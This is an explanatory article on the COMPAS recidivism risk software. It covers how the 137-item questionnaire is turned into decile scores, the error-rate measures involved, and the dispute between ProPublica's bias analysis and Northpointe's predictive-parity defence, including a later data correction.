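# Bias in recidivism risk scores: the COMPAS dispute, its 137-question form and the costs of complexity and secrecy

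## What COMPAS is and how a questionnaire becomes a score

COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, is commercial software that American courts, jails, probation offices and prisons use to estimate how likely a person is to be arrested again. Staff enter a person's criminal record and questionnaire answers, and the software returns a set of scores from 1 to 10. Northpointe, now called equivant, built the software and has kept part of the formula secret.

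COMPAS became famous when *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), an investigation for the newsroom ProPublica, reported that the tool wrongly flagged black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white ones. Northpointe rejected the charge and argued that its scores were equally accurate for both groups. Other critics care less about either claim than about the length and secrecy of the form, and some object to scoring people by rearrest at all. All of these arguments depend on what the score is, and it is not a percentage chance of reoffending.

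Tim Brennan, who taught statistics at the University of Colorado, founded Northpointe in 1989 with Dave Wells, who ran a corrections programme in Traverse City, Michigan. Wells had already built a system for classifying the prisoners in his jail. Brennan told ProPublica that he wanted to improve on the Level of Service Inventory (LSI), a leading risk score from Canada, with a tool that covered the major theories of why people commit crimes. This aim partly explains why the form is so long.

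Sources give different years for COMPAS's origin. Northpointe's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012) gives 1998, equivant's marketing page *Behind-the-Scenes* gives 1996, and *Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions (COMPAS)*, a profile in the US government's Public Safety Risk Assessment Clearinghouse, gives 2004. Brennan and Wells sold Northpointe to Constellation Software, a Toronto conglomerate, in 2011.

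Agencies use COMPAS at nearly every stage of decisions about accused and convicted people. According to Severson's *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* (2026), hundreds of jurisdictions use it. In Fort Lauderdale, Broward County, Florida, risk scores inform the amount of bail. New York State tried COMPAS on probationers in 2001 and had extended it to every probation department outside New York City by 2010. Wisconsin's corrections department adopted it statewide in 2012 for every stage from sentencing to parole, and attaches the results to the confidential presentence report that judges read in felony cases. Michigan has run an assessment with every such report since February 2014, according to the Michigan Department of Corrections' *Administration and Use of COMPAS in the Presentence Investigation Report* (2017), and uses a separate version for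 prisoners whom the parole board may release. At the New Mexico jail Severson studied, staff run COMPAS within 72 hours of admission to help decide how securely to house each person.

Those decisions depend on different predictions, such as whether a person will come to court, fight in jail or offend again after release, so Northpointe sells COMPAS in parts and each agency picks the ones it wants. The bail version, for example, has its own score. According to Stanford Law School's *COMPAS PRRS II Factsheet* (2019), this score predicts missed court dates and new felony arrests before trial, and Northpointe developed it on 2,831 felony defendants in Kent County, Michigan. The dispute over racial bias mostly concerns two other scores, for general recidivism (any new offence) and for violent recidivism.

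### From answers to scales

To complete a COMPAS form for a man awaiting sentence, a probation officer first enters from official records how many times police have arrested him, how many jail terms of 30 days or more he has served, and how often he picked up a new charge while on probation. The man himself supplies the rest. On one New York form, Livingston County's *Interview Questions*, the officer asks how long he has lived at his address and whether anyone can verify it, and a self-report sheet follows. ProPublica's reporters found questions about whether a parent ever went to jail and how often he got into fights at school, along with statements to agree or disagree with, such as "A hungry person has a right to steal." Race is not among the questions. The full form has 137 items, each a question or an entry from the record.

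Northpointe's *COMPAS Risk & Need Assessment System* (2012), a sheet of replies to prospective customers, describes three ways agencies can collect the answers. The person being assessed can fill in the form alone, the officer can read the questions out word for word, or the two can work through it as a guided conversation. Northpointe says this takes ten minutes to an hour, depending on how many parts the agency has switched on. Most questions offer fixed answers, which leaves the officer little room for interpretation. Since people may lie, the software also includes a few bizarre and unlikely statements to catch defensive answers, and tests for random or inconsistent ones. Northpointe set these tests to flag the most suspect 5 to 10 percent of people.

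The software then adds up the answers to questions on one theme to produce a scale score. Northpointe's *Measurement & Treatment Implications of COMPAS Core Scales* (2009) lists the questions behind each scale, so some scores can be worked out by hand. The scale for criminal associates has seven items. Three are yes-or-no questions about gang membership, and four ask how many of a person's friends have been arrested, have served time, belong to gangs or take drugs regularly, with the choices none, few, half and most. Northpointe reports that scores on this scale run from 7 to 22. Counting 1 or 2 for each yes-or-no item and 1 to 4 for each of the others gives the same range, so this is very likely how the sum works. Someone with no gang ties who answers "few" to all four questions about friends would then score 3 + 8 = 11.

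One answer can count towards more than one scale. The question about drug-taking friends also counts towards a scale called criminal opportunity, along with questions about boredom, unemployment and crime in the neighbourhood.

### From scales to a raw score

Most scales only describe the person. The risk scores are calculated from a few inputs, each of which may be a whole scale or a single number such as age. Equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, addressed to a journal that had published a critical study in 2018, points out that most of the 137 items are not used in any risk formula.

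For violent recidivism, Northpointe printed the formula in the 2012 guide. With subscripts added to keep the five weights apart, it reads:

$$\begin{aligned}\text{violent risk} = {}&-w_1(\text{current age}) - w_2(\text{age at first arrest}) + w_3(\text{history of violence})\\ &+ w_4(\text{vocational/educational problems}) + w_5(\text{history of noncompliance})\end{aligned}$$

The last three inputs are scales. The history of violence scale uses nine items about past violent offences, weapons and injuries to victims. The vocational and educational problems scale uses eleven items, and the history of noncompliance scale uses five about failures under supervision, such as breaking the terms of probation. Both ages have negative weights, so a person scores lower the older they are now and the older they were at first arrest. Northpointe set the size of each weight according to how strongly the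 input was associated with new offences against persons in its study data.

It did not publish the weights, and Severson could still describe them as proprietary in January 2026. Even the shape of the formula is uncertain. Northpointe has since called the printed version an informal description, according to *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020), a reply by academic critics to the company's researchers, and age may enter it as a curve. (equivant now also sells a shorter tool, the COMPAS-R Core, and advertises its item weights as clear and easy to explain.)

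The raw score is the sum of the weighted inputs and has no natural unit. In Northpointe's reference sample, raw violent scores ranged from −4.06 to 1.85, with an average of −1.73.

The guide has several pages on "counter-intuitive predictions", evidently because probation officers found some results baffling. One example is a hypothetical 51-year-old with two earlier arrests for misdemeanour assault and one each for domestic violence, a violent property offence and a weapons offence. His history of violence is in the top tenth, yet his violent risk score is 3 out of 10, because he was first arrested at 33 and has a clean record under supervision. If he were 25 and had first been arrested at 16, his score would be 8.

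The guide leaves out the arithmetic, but its conversion table allows a rough estimate. If both scores come from the general reference group, the two changes of age moved the raw score by between 1.0 and 1.5 points. The standard deviation in that group, a measure of how far people typically lie from the average, is 0.89. Age alone can therefore move a person across a good part of the score range.

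A defendant's current offence does not count towards the violent score. Northpointe says past violence predicts future violence but the current charge does not, except for sexual and domestic assault, for which it recommends separate tools.

### From raw score to decile

No judge sees −1.6 on a report. The software ranks the raw score against a norm group, a reference population whose scores Northpointe has put in order from lowest to highest and cut into ten groups of roughly equal size. The number of the group is the decile score. For violent recidivism in the composite norm group, which mixes people from prison, parole, jail and probation, the bands end at these raw scores:

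| Decile | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest raw score | −2.9 | −2.5 | −2.2 | −2.0 | −1.7 | −1.5 | −1.2 | −1.0 | −0.6 | 1.9 |

If the man awaiting sentence has a raw score of −1.6, it falls between the upper limits for decile 5 (−1.7) and decile 6 (−1.5), so his decile score is 6. Deciles 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high, so the report shows him as medium risk.

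The decile bands cover very different ranges of raw scores. Decile 8 spans a fifth of a point and decile 10 spans two and a half points, so two people who both score 10 may differ much more in raw score than someone with a 6 and someone with an 8. When many people share one value, the software skips deciles. Thirty percent of the composite group have a 0 for noncompliance, which fills the first three deciles, so they all get a 1 and no one gets a 2 or 3.

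About 40 percent of the norm group is therefore rated low risk, 30 percent medium and 30 percent high, however often the group as a whole reoffends. Northpointe warns in its guide that decile scores have meaning only relative to the norm group, and that in a group of very violent offenders a low decile would not necessarily indicate a low risk of violence.

The choice of group therefore matters, and the agency makes it with the company's advice. The 2012 guide lists eight groups: prison and parole, jail, probation and a composite, each for men and for women. By default, women are ranked only against other women. The table above pools both sexes, so a real report on this man would use slightly different limits.

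The composite group is 7,381 people, drawn from over 30,000 assessments that agencies carried out between January 2004 and November 2005. According to *Comparison of CORE Norm Groups*, a draft report from Wisconsin's corrections department, 52.6 percent came from probation agencies, 33.8 percent from state prisons and parole agencies and 13.6 percent from jails. All the probation cases came from New York, so more than half of the people Wisconsin had been ranking its offenders against were New York probationers from a decade earlier.

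When Wisconsin compared its own numbers with this group's, its probationers scored lower than the composite on every scale and its prisoners scored higher, as one would expect with a mixed group. The draft recommended switching to a Wisconsin norm group.

Such a switch can change the man's risk level, as an invented example shows. Suppose the raw scores in one norm group all lie half a point above the composite, as a prison population's might. Every limit in the table moves up by 0.5, so decile 3 now ends at −1.7 and decile 4 at −1.5, and the man with −1.6 becomes a 4, which is low risk. In a milder group whose scores all lie half a point below the composite, decile 7 ends at −1.7 and decile 8 at −1.5, so he becomes an 8, which is high risk. His answers and record are the same in all three cases. The half-point shift is invented, and real groups may not differ by so much, but it is only a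 little over half a standard deviation.

Agencies can also change the cutoffs between low, medium and high risk. Northpointe's sheet for customers suggests that a rural community might start "high" for violence at a score of 7, while a city might keep it at 8 or consider 9. Staff may overrule the result. Northpointe expected them to do so in 8 to 15 percent of cases, but the rate in the New Mexico jail was about 4.8 percent.

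The ranking is still informative. New York State's Division of Criminal Justice Services (DCJS) followed 16,303 people who began probation outside New York City in 2009. About a tenth of them fell into each decile, as the design intends, and the rearrest rate rose with each step up the scale. But a judge cannot tell from the score alone how much higher the rate is at a 6 than at a 5, or what the rate is at either score.

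### Risk scales and needs scales

A COMPAS results page has many more bars than the two that ProPublica publicised. In a Northpointe sample dated 2006, the top four bars are risk scales, which predict violence, recidivism, failure to appear in court and "community non-compliance". Below them is a long column of other bars, including criminal history, drug use, money, housing, family and boredom. Most of these are needs scales, which describe problems that a probation officer or a treatment programme might address. A high score for substance abuse, for example, is a reason to offer drug treatment, and Northpointe did not design it as a forecast.

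Needs scales have their own labels ("unlikely", "probable" and "highly probable") and their own cutoffs. For substance abuse, "highly probable" starts at decile 5, which is only medium on a risk scale. The man with "few" troublesome friends and a sum of 11 is in decile 7 for criminal associates, so his report would show a "probable" problem there.

The risk and needs scales overlap. Northpointe writes in its guide that it does not use needs scales to predict recidivism directly, but the vocational and educational scale, which the guide lists among the needs, is one of the five inputs to the violent risk formula. Trouble at school or in finding work can therefore both mark a person as needing help and raise their violent risk score.

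Courts do not always keep the two apart either. In Michigan, staff are not supposed to base the choice between prison and community supervision on the results. When two judges in Kalamazoo County received the needs results with almost 350 presentence reports, they said the results had not changed their sentences but had let them fit the terms of probation to the person. Angwin and colleagues found a different use in Barron County, Wisconsin. Paul Zilly had stolen a push lawnmower and some tools, and in February 2013 the prosecutor and the defence agreed on a year in county jail. The judge looked at Zilly's scores, which were high for violence and medium for general recidivism, and called them "about as bad as it could be". He rejected the deal and imposed two years in state prison.

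### The vocabulary of error

Researchers test a score like Zilly's by choosing an outcome and checking later whether it occurred. The outcome is nearly always a new arrest, because researchers can't observe the crimes that police miss. Northpointe built the general recidivism scale to predict a new misdemeanour or felony within two years, while Michigan's scales predict a felony arrest within three. Studies that use different outcomes are not directly comparable.

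This example uses 100 invented people who were all scored two years ago. "Higher risk" means a decile of 5 or more, which includes both medium and high.

| | Rearrested | Not rearrested | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher risk (5–10) | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Low risk (1–4) | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The **base rate** is the share of the whole group whom police arrested again, here 40 of 100 people, or 40 percent. It does not measure how well the tool works.

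The **false positive rate** is the share of people who were not rearrested but had the higher-risk label, here 20 of 60, or 33 percent. The **false negative rate** is the share of people who were rearrested but had the low-risk label, here 10 of 40, or 25 percent.

The **positive predictive value** is the share of people labelled higher risk who went on to a new arrest. Here it was 30 out of 50, or 60 percent.

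Much of the dispute over COMPAS is about which of two fractions to look at. The 20 people who were labelled higher risk but never rearrested are a third of everyone who was never rearrested and two fifths of everyone labelled higher risk. A defendant who knows he will not reoffend has reason to care about the first fraction, since it is his chance of being wrongly labelled. A judge sees only the label and does not know who will reoffend, so the second fraction is closer to her question.

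All of these except the base rate depend on the cutoff for higher risk, so they can change even when nobody's score does. Suppose 26 of the 100 people score 8 or more, and 20 of those 26 were rearrested. If only those 26 count as higher risk, the false positive rate drops to 6 of 60, or 10 percent, the positive predictive value rises to 20 of 26, or 77 percent, and the false negative rate doubles to 50 percent.

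Researchers who want a measure that does not depend on the cutoff score use the **AUC**, or area under the curve. The curve plots the two kinds of error against each other as the cutoff moves. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen person who was rearrested had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who was not, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

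The table gives 40 × 60 = 2,400 pairs of one person who was rearrested and one who was not. In 30 × 40 = 1,200 of them, the rearrested person has the higher label. In another 1,000 the labels are the same, and each tie counts as half, which adds 500. The AUC based on the two labels alone is therefore 1,700 / 2,400, or about 0.71. This is typical of COMPAS. The studies in Northpointe's guide report AUCs from 0.65 to 0.74, and the company calls anything from 0.70 to 0.75 moderate to strong.

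People often misread an AUC of 0.71 as meaning that 71 percent of predictions come true. Angwin and colleagues gave the "accuracy rate" in Northpointe's 2009 study of 2,328 people as 68 percent, which matches the low end of the AUCs, 0.68 to 0.71, that the company reported for that sample. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so adding two to every decile score would leave it unchanged, even though many people would move from low risk to medium.

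## ProPublica's case: false alarms fall more often on black defendants

Before 2016, studies that compared COMPAS across races mostly measured only overall accuracy. Northpointe's 2009 study put the accuracy of its recidivism score at 67 percent for black men and 69 percent for white men. In 2010 researchers at Florida State University called the scores' accuracy in Broward County "equivalent" across races. But two groups can have the same AUC even when one has more false alarms and the other more misses. Angwin and colleagues also compared the kinds of mistakes made for each group.

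Their article opens with two thefts. In spring 2014 Brisha Borden, who was 18 and black, and a friend picked up an unlocked child's bicycle and scooter, together worth $80, in a suburb of Fort Lauderdale. They dropped both when a woman ran after them shouting that the things belonged to her child. Police arrested both girls for burglary and petty theft. The summer before, Vernon Prater, who was 41 and white, had shoplifted $86.35 worth of tools from a Home Depot. Prater had served five years in prison for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery, while Borden's record consisted of juvenile misdemeanours. COMPAS gave Borden an 8 and Prater a 3. Two years later Borden had no new charges, and Prater was serving eight years for breaking into a warehouse and stealing electronics.

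Borden's score may or may not have affected her bond. The judge, John Hurley, raised the recommended bond from $0 to $1,000 for each girl, and they spent two nights in jail. He told the reporters he couldn't recall whether the scores had influenced him and said he had not relied on COMPAS for a couple of years.

The article has three more pairs like this one. They illustrate the complaint, but reporters with 7,000 cases to choose from could find such pairs for any score that makes mistakes. Age probably also explains much of the gap between Borden and Prater. In the reporters' analysis, defendants under 25 were 2.5 times as likely as middle-aged defendants to get a medium or high score, other things being equal. The evidence for bias therefore has to come from the whole set of records.

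### How the reporters built the data

Broward County's sheriff adopted COMPAS in 2008 to help decide who could safely wait for trial at home, as an alternative to building another jail. Since then staff have scored nearly everyone soon after booking, and Florida has strong open-records laws. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016), the methods paper behind ProPublica's article, describes how ProPublica analyzed the records.

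ProPublica used a public records request to get the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014. It dropped assessments from parole, probation and other later stages because the county mainly uses the tool before trial, which left 11,757 people. To learn what each person did next, it downloaded about 80,000 criminal records, up to April 1, 2016, from the county clerk's website and matched them to the scores by first name, last name and date of birth. It also collected jail and prison records, so that time behind bars would not count as time without a new offence.

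Misspelt names and wrong birth dates led to some false matches. In a random sample of 400 cases, the reporters found an error rate of 3.75 percent (15 cases), which is too low to produce the racial gap they reported.

They counted someone as a recidivist if the person had a new arrest within two years for an offence committed after the one that led to the score. Traffic tickets, some breaches of local ordinances and arrests for missing a court date did not count. (Counting arrests instead of crimes is the root of a separate objection to all such scores.)

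The last step kept 7,214 people who either had a new arrest within two years or had spent at least two years outside jail and prison. That rule kept too many rearrested people, and nobody pointed this out in print until 2019.

### The two tables

Larson and colleagues then sorted people by label and outcome, counting every score of 5 or more as higher risk. These are the results for the 3,696 black defendants:

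| Black defendants | Rearrested | Not rearrested | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher risk (5–10) | 1,369 | 805 | 2,174 |
| Low risk (1–4) | 532 | 990 | 1,522 |
| Total | 1,901 | 1,795 | 3,696 |

And for the 2,454 white defendants:

| White defendants | Rearrested | Not rearrested | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher risk (5–10) | 505 | 349 | 854 |
| Low risk (1–4) | 461 | 1,139 | 1,600 |
| Total | 966 | 1,488 | 2,454 |

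ProPublica published its files, and Elements of Data Science's *Predicting Crime*, a teaching notebook, reproduces these counts exactly.

The false positive rate uses only the "not rearrested" column:

$$\text{black: } \frac{805}{1{,}795} = 45\% \qquad\qquad \text{white: } \frac{349}{1{,}488} = 23\%$$

The false negative rate uses only the "rearrested" column:

$$\text{black: } \frac{532}{1{,}901} = 28\% \qquad\qquad \text{white: } \frac{461}{966} = 48\%$$

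The label was wrong at similar rates for both groups, 36 percent for black defendants and 33 percent for white ones. But 60 percent of the mistakes about black defendants were false alarms, compared with 43 percent of those about white defendants. If black defendants had had the same false positive rate as white defendants, about 421 of those without a new arrest would have had the higher-risk label, instead of 805.

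A defendant in the Broward jail who will not reoffend therefore has a 45 percent chance of being wrongly labeled high risk if he is black and a 23 percent chance if he is white. His later good conduct cannot change the label, because he is scored first. The positive predictive value does not measure his chance of a wrong label, since it is calculated over everyone labeled high risk, including people who reoffend.

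Northpointe replied that such error rates are of no practical use to officials and that predictive value is the right test. ProPublica answered in July 2016 by quoting Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, who said the system might be unbiased "from the perspective of the sentencer" but biased from the defendant's. Danielle Citron, a law professor at the University of Maryland, added that the point of due process is to protect people from false accusation.

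The two measures are easy to mix up, and the same reply does so. It gives 45 percent as the share of "black, higher risk defendants" whom the software misclassified, and 23 percent for "comparably scored" white defendants. Those figures are the shares of defendants with no new arrest who had been labeled higher risk. Among defendants labeled higher risk, 805 of 2,174 black defendants (37 percent) and 349 of 854 white defendants (41 percent) had no new arrest, so white defendants did slightly worse on the measure the reply literally describes.

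### Rearrested people kept past the cutoff

ProPublica's records end on April 1, 2016, so only people scored by April 1, 2014 could have two full years of follow-up. Suppose COMPAS scored two people in September 2014, and police arrested one of them again in January 2015. ProPublica's rule keeps the rearrested person in the data and drops the other, who lacks two years outside jail. Matias Barenstein, an economist at the US Federal Trade Commission writing in a private capacity, noticed this by plotting people by the date of their score. In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), he counted 998 people who should have been excluded, all of them rearrested.

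Without them the base rate falls from 45.1 to 36.2 percent. As a check, Barenstein estimated the rate from the larger file of 10,331 people, using a method that allows for unequal follow-up, and got 34 percent. The correction affects each measure differently:

| | Black, as published | Black, corrected | White, as published | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3,696 | 3,139 | 2,454 | 2,132 |
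| Base rate | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 45% | 23% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 28% | 48% | 49% |

The false positive rate stays the same because it depends only on people without a new arrest, and the correction removes none of them. The false negative rate barely changes because the 998 extra people had much the same scores as the other rearrested people (62 percent had the higher-risk label, compared with 63 percent of the others). The correction therefore barely affects ProPublica's main finding.

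Some of its other claims do not hold up. Angwin and colleagues wrote that 61 percent of those "deemed likely to re-offend" had a new arrest, which they called somewhat better than a coin flip. The corrected figure is 52 percent. A label assigned at random would be right about as often as defendants overall had a new arrest, so this base rate is a better comparison than a coin flip. The rate for those labeled likely to re-offend was 16 percentage points above the base rate in both versions of the data.

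ProPublica's July reply also argued that the software put too many black defendants in the higher-risk group and too few white ones. It labeled 59 percent of black defendants higher-risk, while police rearrested 51 percent. For white defendants, the figures were 35 and 39 percent. Barenstein's rates imply that about 57 percent of black defendants had the label and 43 percent were rearrested, which strengthens the claim about them. For white defendants, the figures become 32 and 30 percent, so the underestimate disappears. The comparison is a bit odd, since Northpointe never set the cutoff to make the number of labels equal the number of rearrests.

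Northpointe's rebuttal contains the same mistake, because the company reanalysed ProPublica's file and did not notice the extra people.

### Where "higher risk" begins

Northpointe complained that merging medium with high scores inflated the false positive rate. A lower cutoff does raise that rate, but Larson and colleagues had already tried a stricter one, counting only scores of 8 to 10. The false positive rate then drops to 16 percent for black defendants and 5 percent for white defendants.

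In its technical reply to the company, ProPublica called this disparity starker, since the ratio grows from about two to about three. The gap, however, shrinks from 21 percentage points to 11. The ratio matters more if one cares about relative treatment, and the gap if one cares about how many people get a wrong label, but the disparity exists at both cutoffs.

ProPublica defended the lower cutoff by citing Northpointe's own guide, which says that medium and high scores attract more interest from supervising agencies than low ones. In an August 2016 GitHub exchange with a critic, the user abegong (2016), Jeff Larson added that officials who use the score pick a cutoff and that defendants above it face more consequences.

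Northpointe also suspected that the scores came from different norm groups, which would shift the line between low and medium. ProPublica answered that it had used the labels the software gave each defendant. That seems sufficient to me if the question is how the software labeled people in Broward.

Some critics objected to ProPublica's choice of sample. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, point out that Northpointe developed the recidivism scales for people on probation or parole, while everyone in ProPublica's sample was awaiting trial. ProPublica chose pretrial defendants because the county mainly uses the tool for pretrial decisions. If the critics are right, Broward was scoring nearly 12,000 people on scales developed for a different group, so their objection does little to defend the scores.

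### Does criminal record explain the gap?

Black defendants might get higher scores only because they have longer records or are rearrested more often. To test this, Larson and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how much each factor shifts the odds of an outcome when the other factors stay the same. The outcome was a medium or high score, and the factors were race, sex, age band, number of prior offences, whether the current charge was a misdemeanour, and whether the person was rearrested within two years. The model covered 6,172 people, fewer than the tables, because fitting it required details of each person's case.

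They reported that black defendants were still 45 percent more likely than white ones to get a higher score. The published coefficients allow anyone to see where the number comes from. The coefficient for black defendants is 0.477, which multiplies the odds by $e^{0.477} = 1.61$. The model's starting point is a white man in the middle age band, charged with a felony, with no priors and no new arrest. His odds of a higher score are $e^{-1.526} = 0.217$, a probability of 17.9 percent. For a black man who is otherwise identical the odds are $0.217 \times 1.61 = 0.350$, or 25.9 percent, and

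$$\frac{25.9}{17.9} = 1.45$$

The 45 percent figure therefore applies to only one kind of defendant. If both men have five priors, the probability of a higher score in the same model is about 45 percent for the white man and 57 percent for the black man, which makes the black man 26 percent more likely to get one. The racial difference remains, but the 45 percent figure overstates it for people with long records.

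A similar regression for the violent score, on 4,020 people, produced the 77 percent figure that Angwin and colleagues also reported. In it, the reference man's chance of a higher score rises from 9.6 percent if he is white to 17.0 percent if he is black.

Northpointe called ProPublica's model misspecified, partly because it predicts the score from later arrests. ProPublica replied that it was not trying to forecast crime, only to see whether race and score were related after controlling for other factors. That is a reasonable use of a regression, but it can't show that race itself changes anyone's score. The software does not use race, but it does use information the model left out, such as education and employment. Tim Brennan, Northpointe's co-founder, told ProPublica that omitting items correlated with race, such as poverty and joblessness, makes a score less accurate. The 45 percent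 figure may partly reflect what the model left out, and partly its three broad age bands, a weakness that later critics examined.

Northpointe's more basic objection was that ProPublica had ignored base rates, since black defendants were rearrested more often. ProPublica replied by citing the regression and the likelihood ratio, which is the share of rearrested people who had the higher-risk label divided by the share of people not rearrested who had it. The ratio was 1.61 for black defendants and 2.23 for white ones. ProPublica wrongly concluded that a white defendant with a higher score is more likely to reoffend than a black defendant with one. In its own tables, 63 percent of black defendants with higher scores were rearrested, compared with 59 percent of white ones.

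The likelihood ratio measures how far the label shifts the odds of a new arrest, but black and white defendants start from different odds. The higher-risk label raises the odds from 0.65 to 1.45 for white defendants and from 1.06 to 1.70 for black defendants. The label is more informative about white defendants, but black defendants who have it still have higher odds.

Larson and colleagues also looked for this difference in a model that tracks how soon people are rearrested. High-risk white defendants were 3.61 times as likely to reoffend as low-risk white defendants, while the figure for black defendants was 2.99. The reporters called the difference "almost statistically significant", with a p-value of 0.057, and still concluded that the score performs differently by race. They found no such difference for the violent score. Flores and colleagues object that in a sample of over 10,000 people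 even trivial differences can pass the usual threshold of 0.05, so the reporters should have set a much stricter one. I think they are right, and that this is the weakest of ProPublica's statistical claims.

Northpointe found one clear error in this part of the work, overlapping time periods in the records. ProPublica admitted it and said it affected four of 10,985 people.

### The violent score

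Angwin and colleagues called the violent score "remarkably unreliable" because only 20 percent of the people it marked as higher risk (389 of 1,986) were later arrested for a violent crime. That was still two and a half times the rate among people with a low violent score, which was 8 percent (347 of 4,468).

The 20 percent figure is low largely because the outcome is rare. Of the 6,454 people in the sample, 736 had a new violent arrest, about 11 percent. Even a perfect forecaster who had to give out 1,986 labels would have been right on only 37 percent of them. The reporters also used the FBI's definition of violent crime, which covers murder, manslaughter, rape, robbery and aggravated assault but not simple assault. A wider definition would have raised the figure. But Barenstein found that the violent file has the same cutoff error as the general one, which pushes the figure up.

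The racial pattern is the same as for general recidivism. Among people with no new violent arrest, the software had rated 38 percent of black defendants and 18 percent of white defendants higher risk. Among people with a new violent arrest, it had rated 38 percent of black defendants and 63 percent of white defendants low risk.

### What "biased" means here

Abegong's main complaint to Larson was that ProPublica had shown unequal false positive rates and called the score biased, but in all its articles had "never once defined exactly" what it meant by that. To a statistician, a forecast is biased against a group if it overstates that group's risk. Abegong asked whether Larson was claiming this or only that the score was unfair, and Larson told him to look more closely at the published articles.

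The articles' tables suggest that the higher-risk label did not overstate black defendants' risk compared with that of white defendants, though the text does not settle the question. Among defendants with that label in ProPublica's data, the rearrest rate was 4 percentage points higher for black defendants than for white defendants, and 6 points higher after Barenstein's correction.

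## Northpointe's case: the same score means the same risk

A bail judge uses a COMPAS score to estimate how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. If a 7 meant one risk for a black defendant and another for a white one, the score would mislead her about one of them. Northpointe argues in its defence that a score means the same risk for both. It considers a risk score fair if people with the same score are arrested again at the same rate, whatever their race.

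William Dieterich, Christina Mendoza and Northpointe co-founder Tim Brennan made this argument in *COMPAS Risk Scales: Demonstrating Accuracy Equity and Predictive Parity*, which the company released in July 2016, about six weeks after ProPublica's article. Northpointe sells COMPAS and had an obvious interest in the result, but outsiders can check the main figures because the company used ProPublica's published files.

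In *Response to ProPublica*, a summary on its website, equivant accuses the reporters of using "classification statistics that did not take into account the different base rates". The company means the false positive and false negative rates, which group people by an outcome that nobody knows on the day of the hearing. The false positive rate also tends to be higher in a group that police rearrest more often, even if each score means the same risk for everyone.

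Flores and colleagues add that a risk score never predicts that a particular person will offend. Car insurers likewise charge some drivers more without claiming to know which of them will crash, and a high-risk driver who has no accident does not prove the insurer wrong. The comparison is imperfect because a judge must turn the probability into a yes-or-no decision on whether to release the defendant.

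### Two kinds of equal accuracy

The title of Northpointe's report names two standards. **Accuracy equity** means that the AUC is the same for both races, and **predictive parity** means that the positive predictive value is the same for both. Only predictive parity addresses the charge that the scores exaggerate black defendants' risk, because adding half a point to every black defendant's raw score would not change the AUC for black defendants.

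By either standard the two races come out close. The predictive values in ProPublica's own tables were 63 percent for black defendants and 59 percent for white ones. The AUCs are also similar, including those from the people who made the accusation:

| Who calculated it | Score | White | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northpointe's researchers, 2009 (men) | General | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Larson and colleagues | General | 0.625 | 0.623 |
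| Flores and colleagues | General | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Flores and colleagues | Violent | 0.68 | 0.70 |

ProPublica's figures are lower partly because the reporters ranked people by three labels instead of ten deciles, which creates many ties. They also used a variant of the AUC that accounts for how soon people were rearrested. When they used all ten deciles, the figure for all defendants rose from 0.636 to 0.664. The other figures are in the middle of the range of 0.65 to 0.74 that Northpointe's guide gives for the company's own studies.

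### Does the line from score to rearrest differ by race?

Anthony Flores, Kristin Bechtel and Christopher Lowenkamp published the most careful version of the defence in September 2016, in the journal *Federal Probation*. Flores taught at California State University, Bakersfield, and Bechtel worked at the Crime and Justice Institute. Lowenkamp worked for the probation office of the federal courts and had co-written a study that cleared the courts' own risk tool of racial bias. The three wrote that they were not advocating for COMPAS or endorsing risk scores at sentencing. They feared that ProPublica's article would stall efforts to reduce imprisonment, because they believed that statistical tools predict better than officials' unaided judgement. They acknowledged that their own article had not gone through blind review.

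They kept the 5,278 black and white defendants from the file ProPublica had used for its regression. These are the shares who had a new arrest within two years:

| Risk level | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Low (1–4) | 29% | 35% |
| Medium (5–7) | 53% | 56% |
| High (8–10) | 73% | 75% |
| Everyone | 39% | 52% |

Black and white defendants' reoffending rates differ by 13 percentage points overall, but by only 2 to 6 points among people with the same label. The largest difference, among low-risk defendants, may be partly due to the width of the band. "Low" covers the bottom four deciles, and white defendants' scores cluster towards the bottom of the scale, so low-risk black defendants are more likely than low-risk white defendants to have a 4 rather than a 1.

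To compare people score by score, Flores and colleagues borrowed a method that psychologists use to check school and employment tests for bias. It fits a line from score to outcome for each group and asks whether the lines coincide. If $p$ is the chance of a new arrest, the model is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a + b\,(\text{decile}) + c\,(\text{black}) + d\,(\text{decile}\times\text{black})$$

with further terms for age and sex. The variable "black" is 1 for black defendants and 0 for white ones. If $c$ is not zero, one group's line is higher than the other's, so the same score means a different risk. If $d$ is not zero, one line is steeper, so the score separates risky from safe people better in one group.

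For general recidivism, the lines for black and white defendants nearly coincide. Each one-decile increase in the score multiplies the odds of a new arrest by 1.30. Black defendants have 1.45 times the odds of white defendants of the same age and sex, but only 1.09 times the odds when the score is also the same, a difference small enough to be due to chance. If a white defendant has a 50 percent chance of a new arrest, a black defendant of the same age, sex and score has about a 52 percent chance. The slopes also barely differ.

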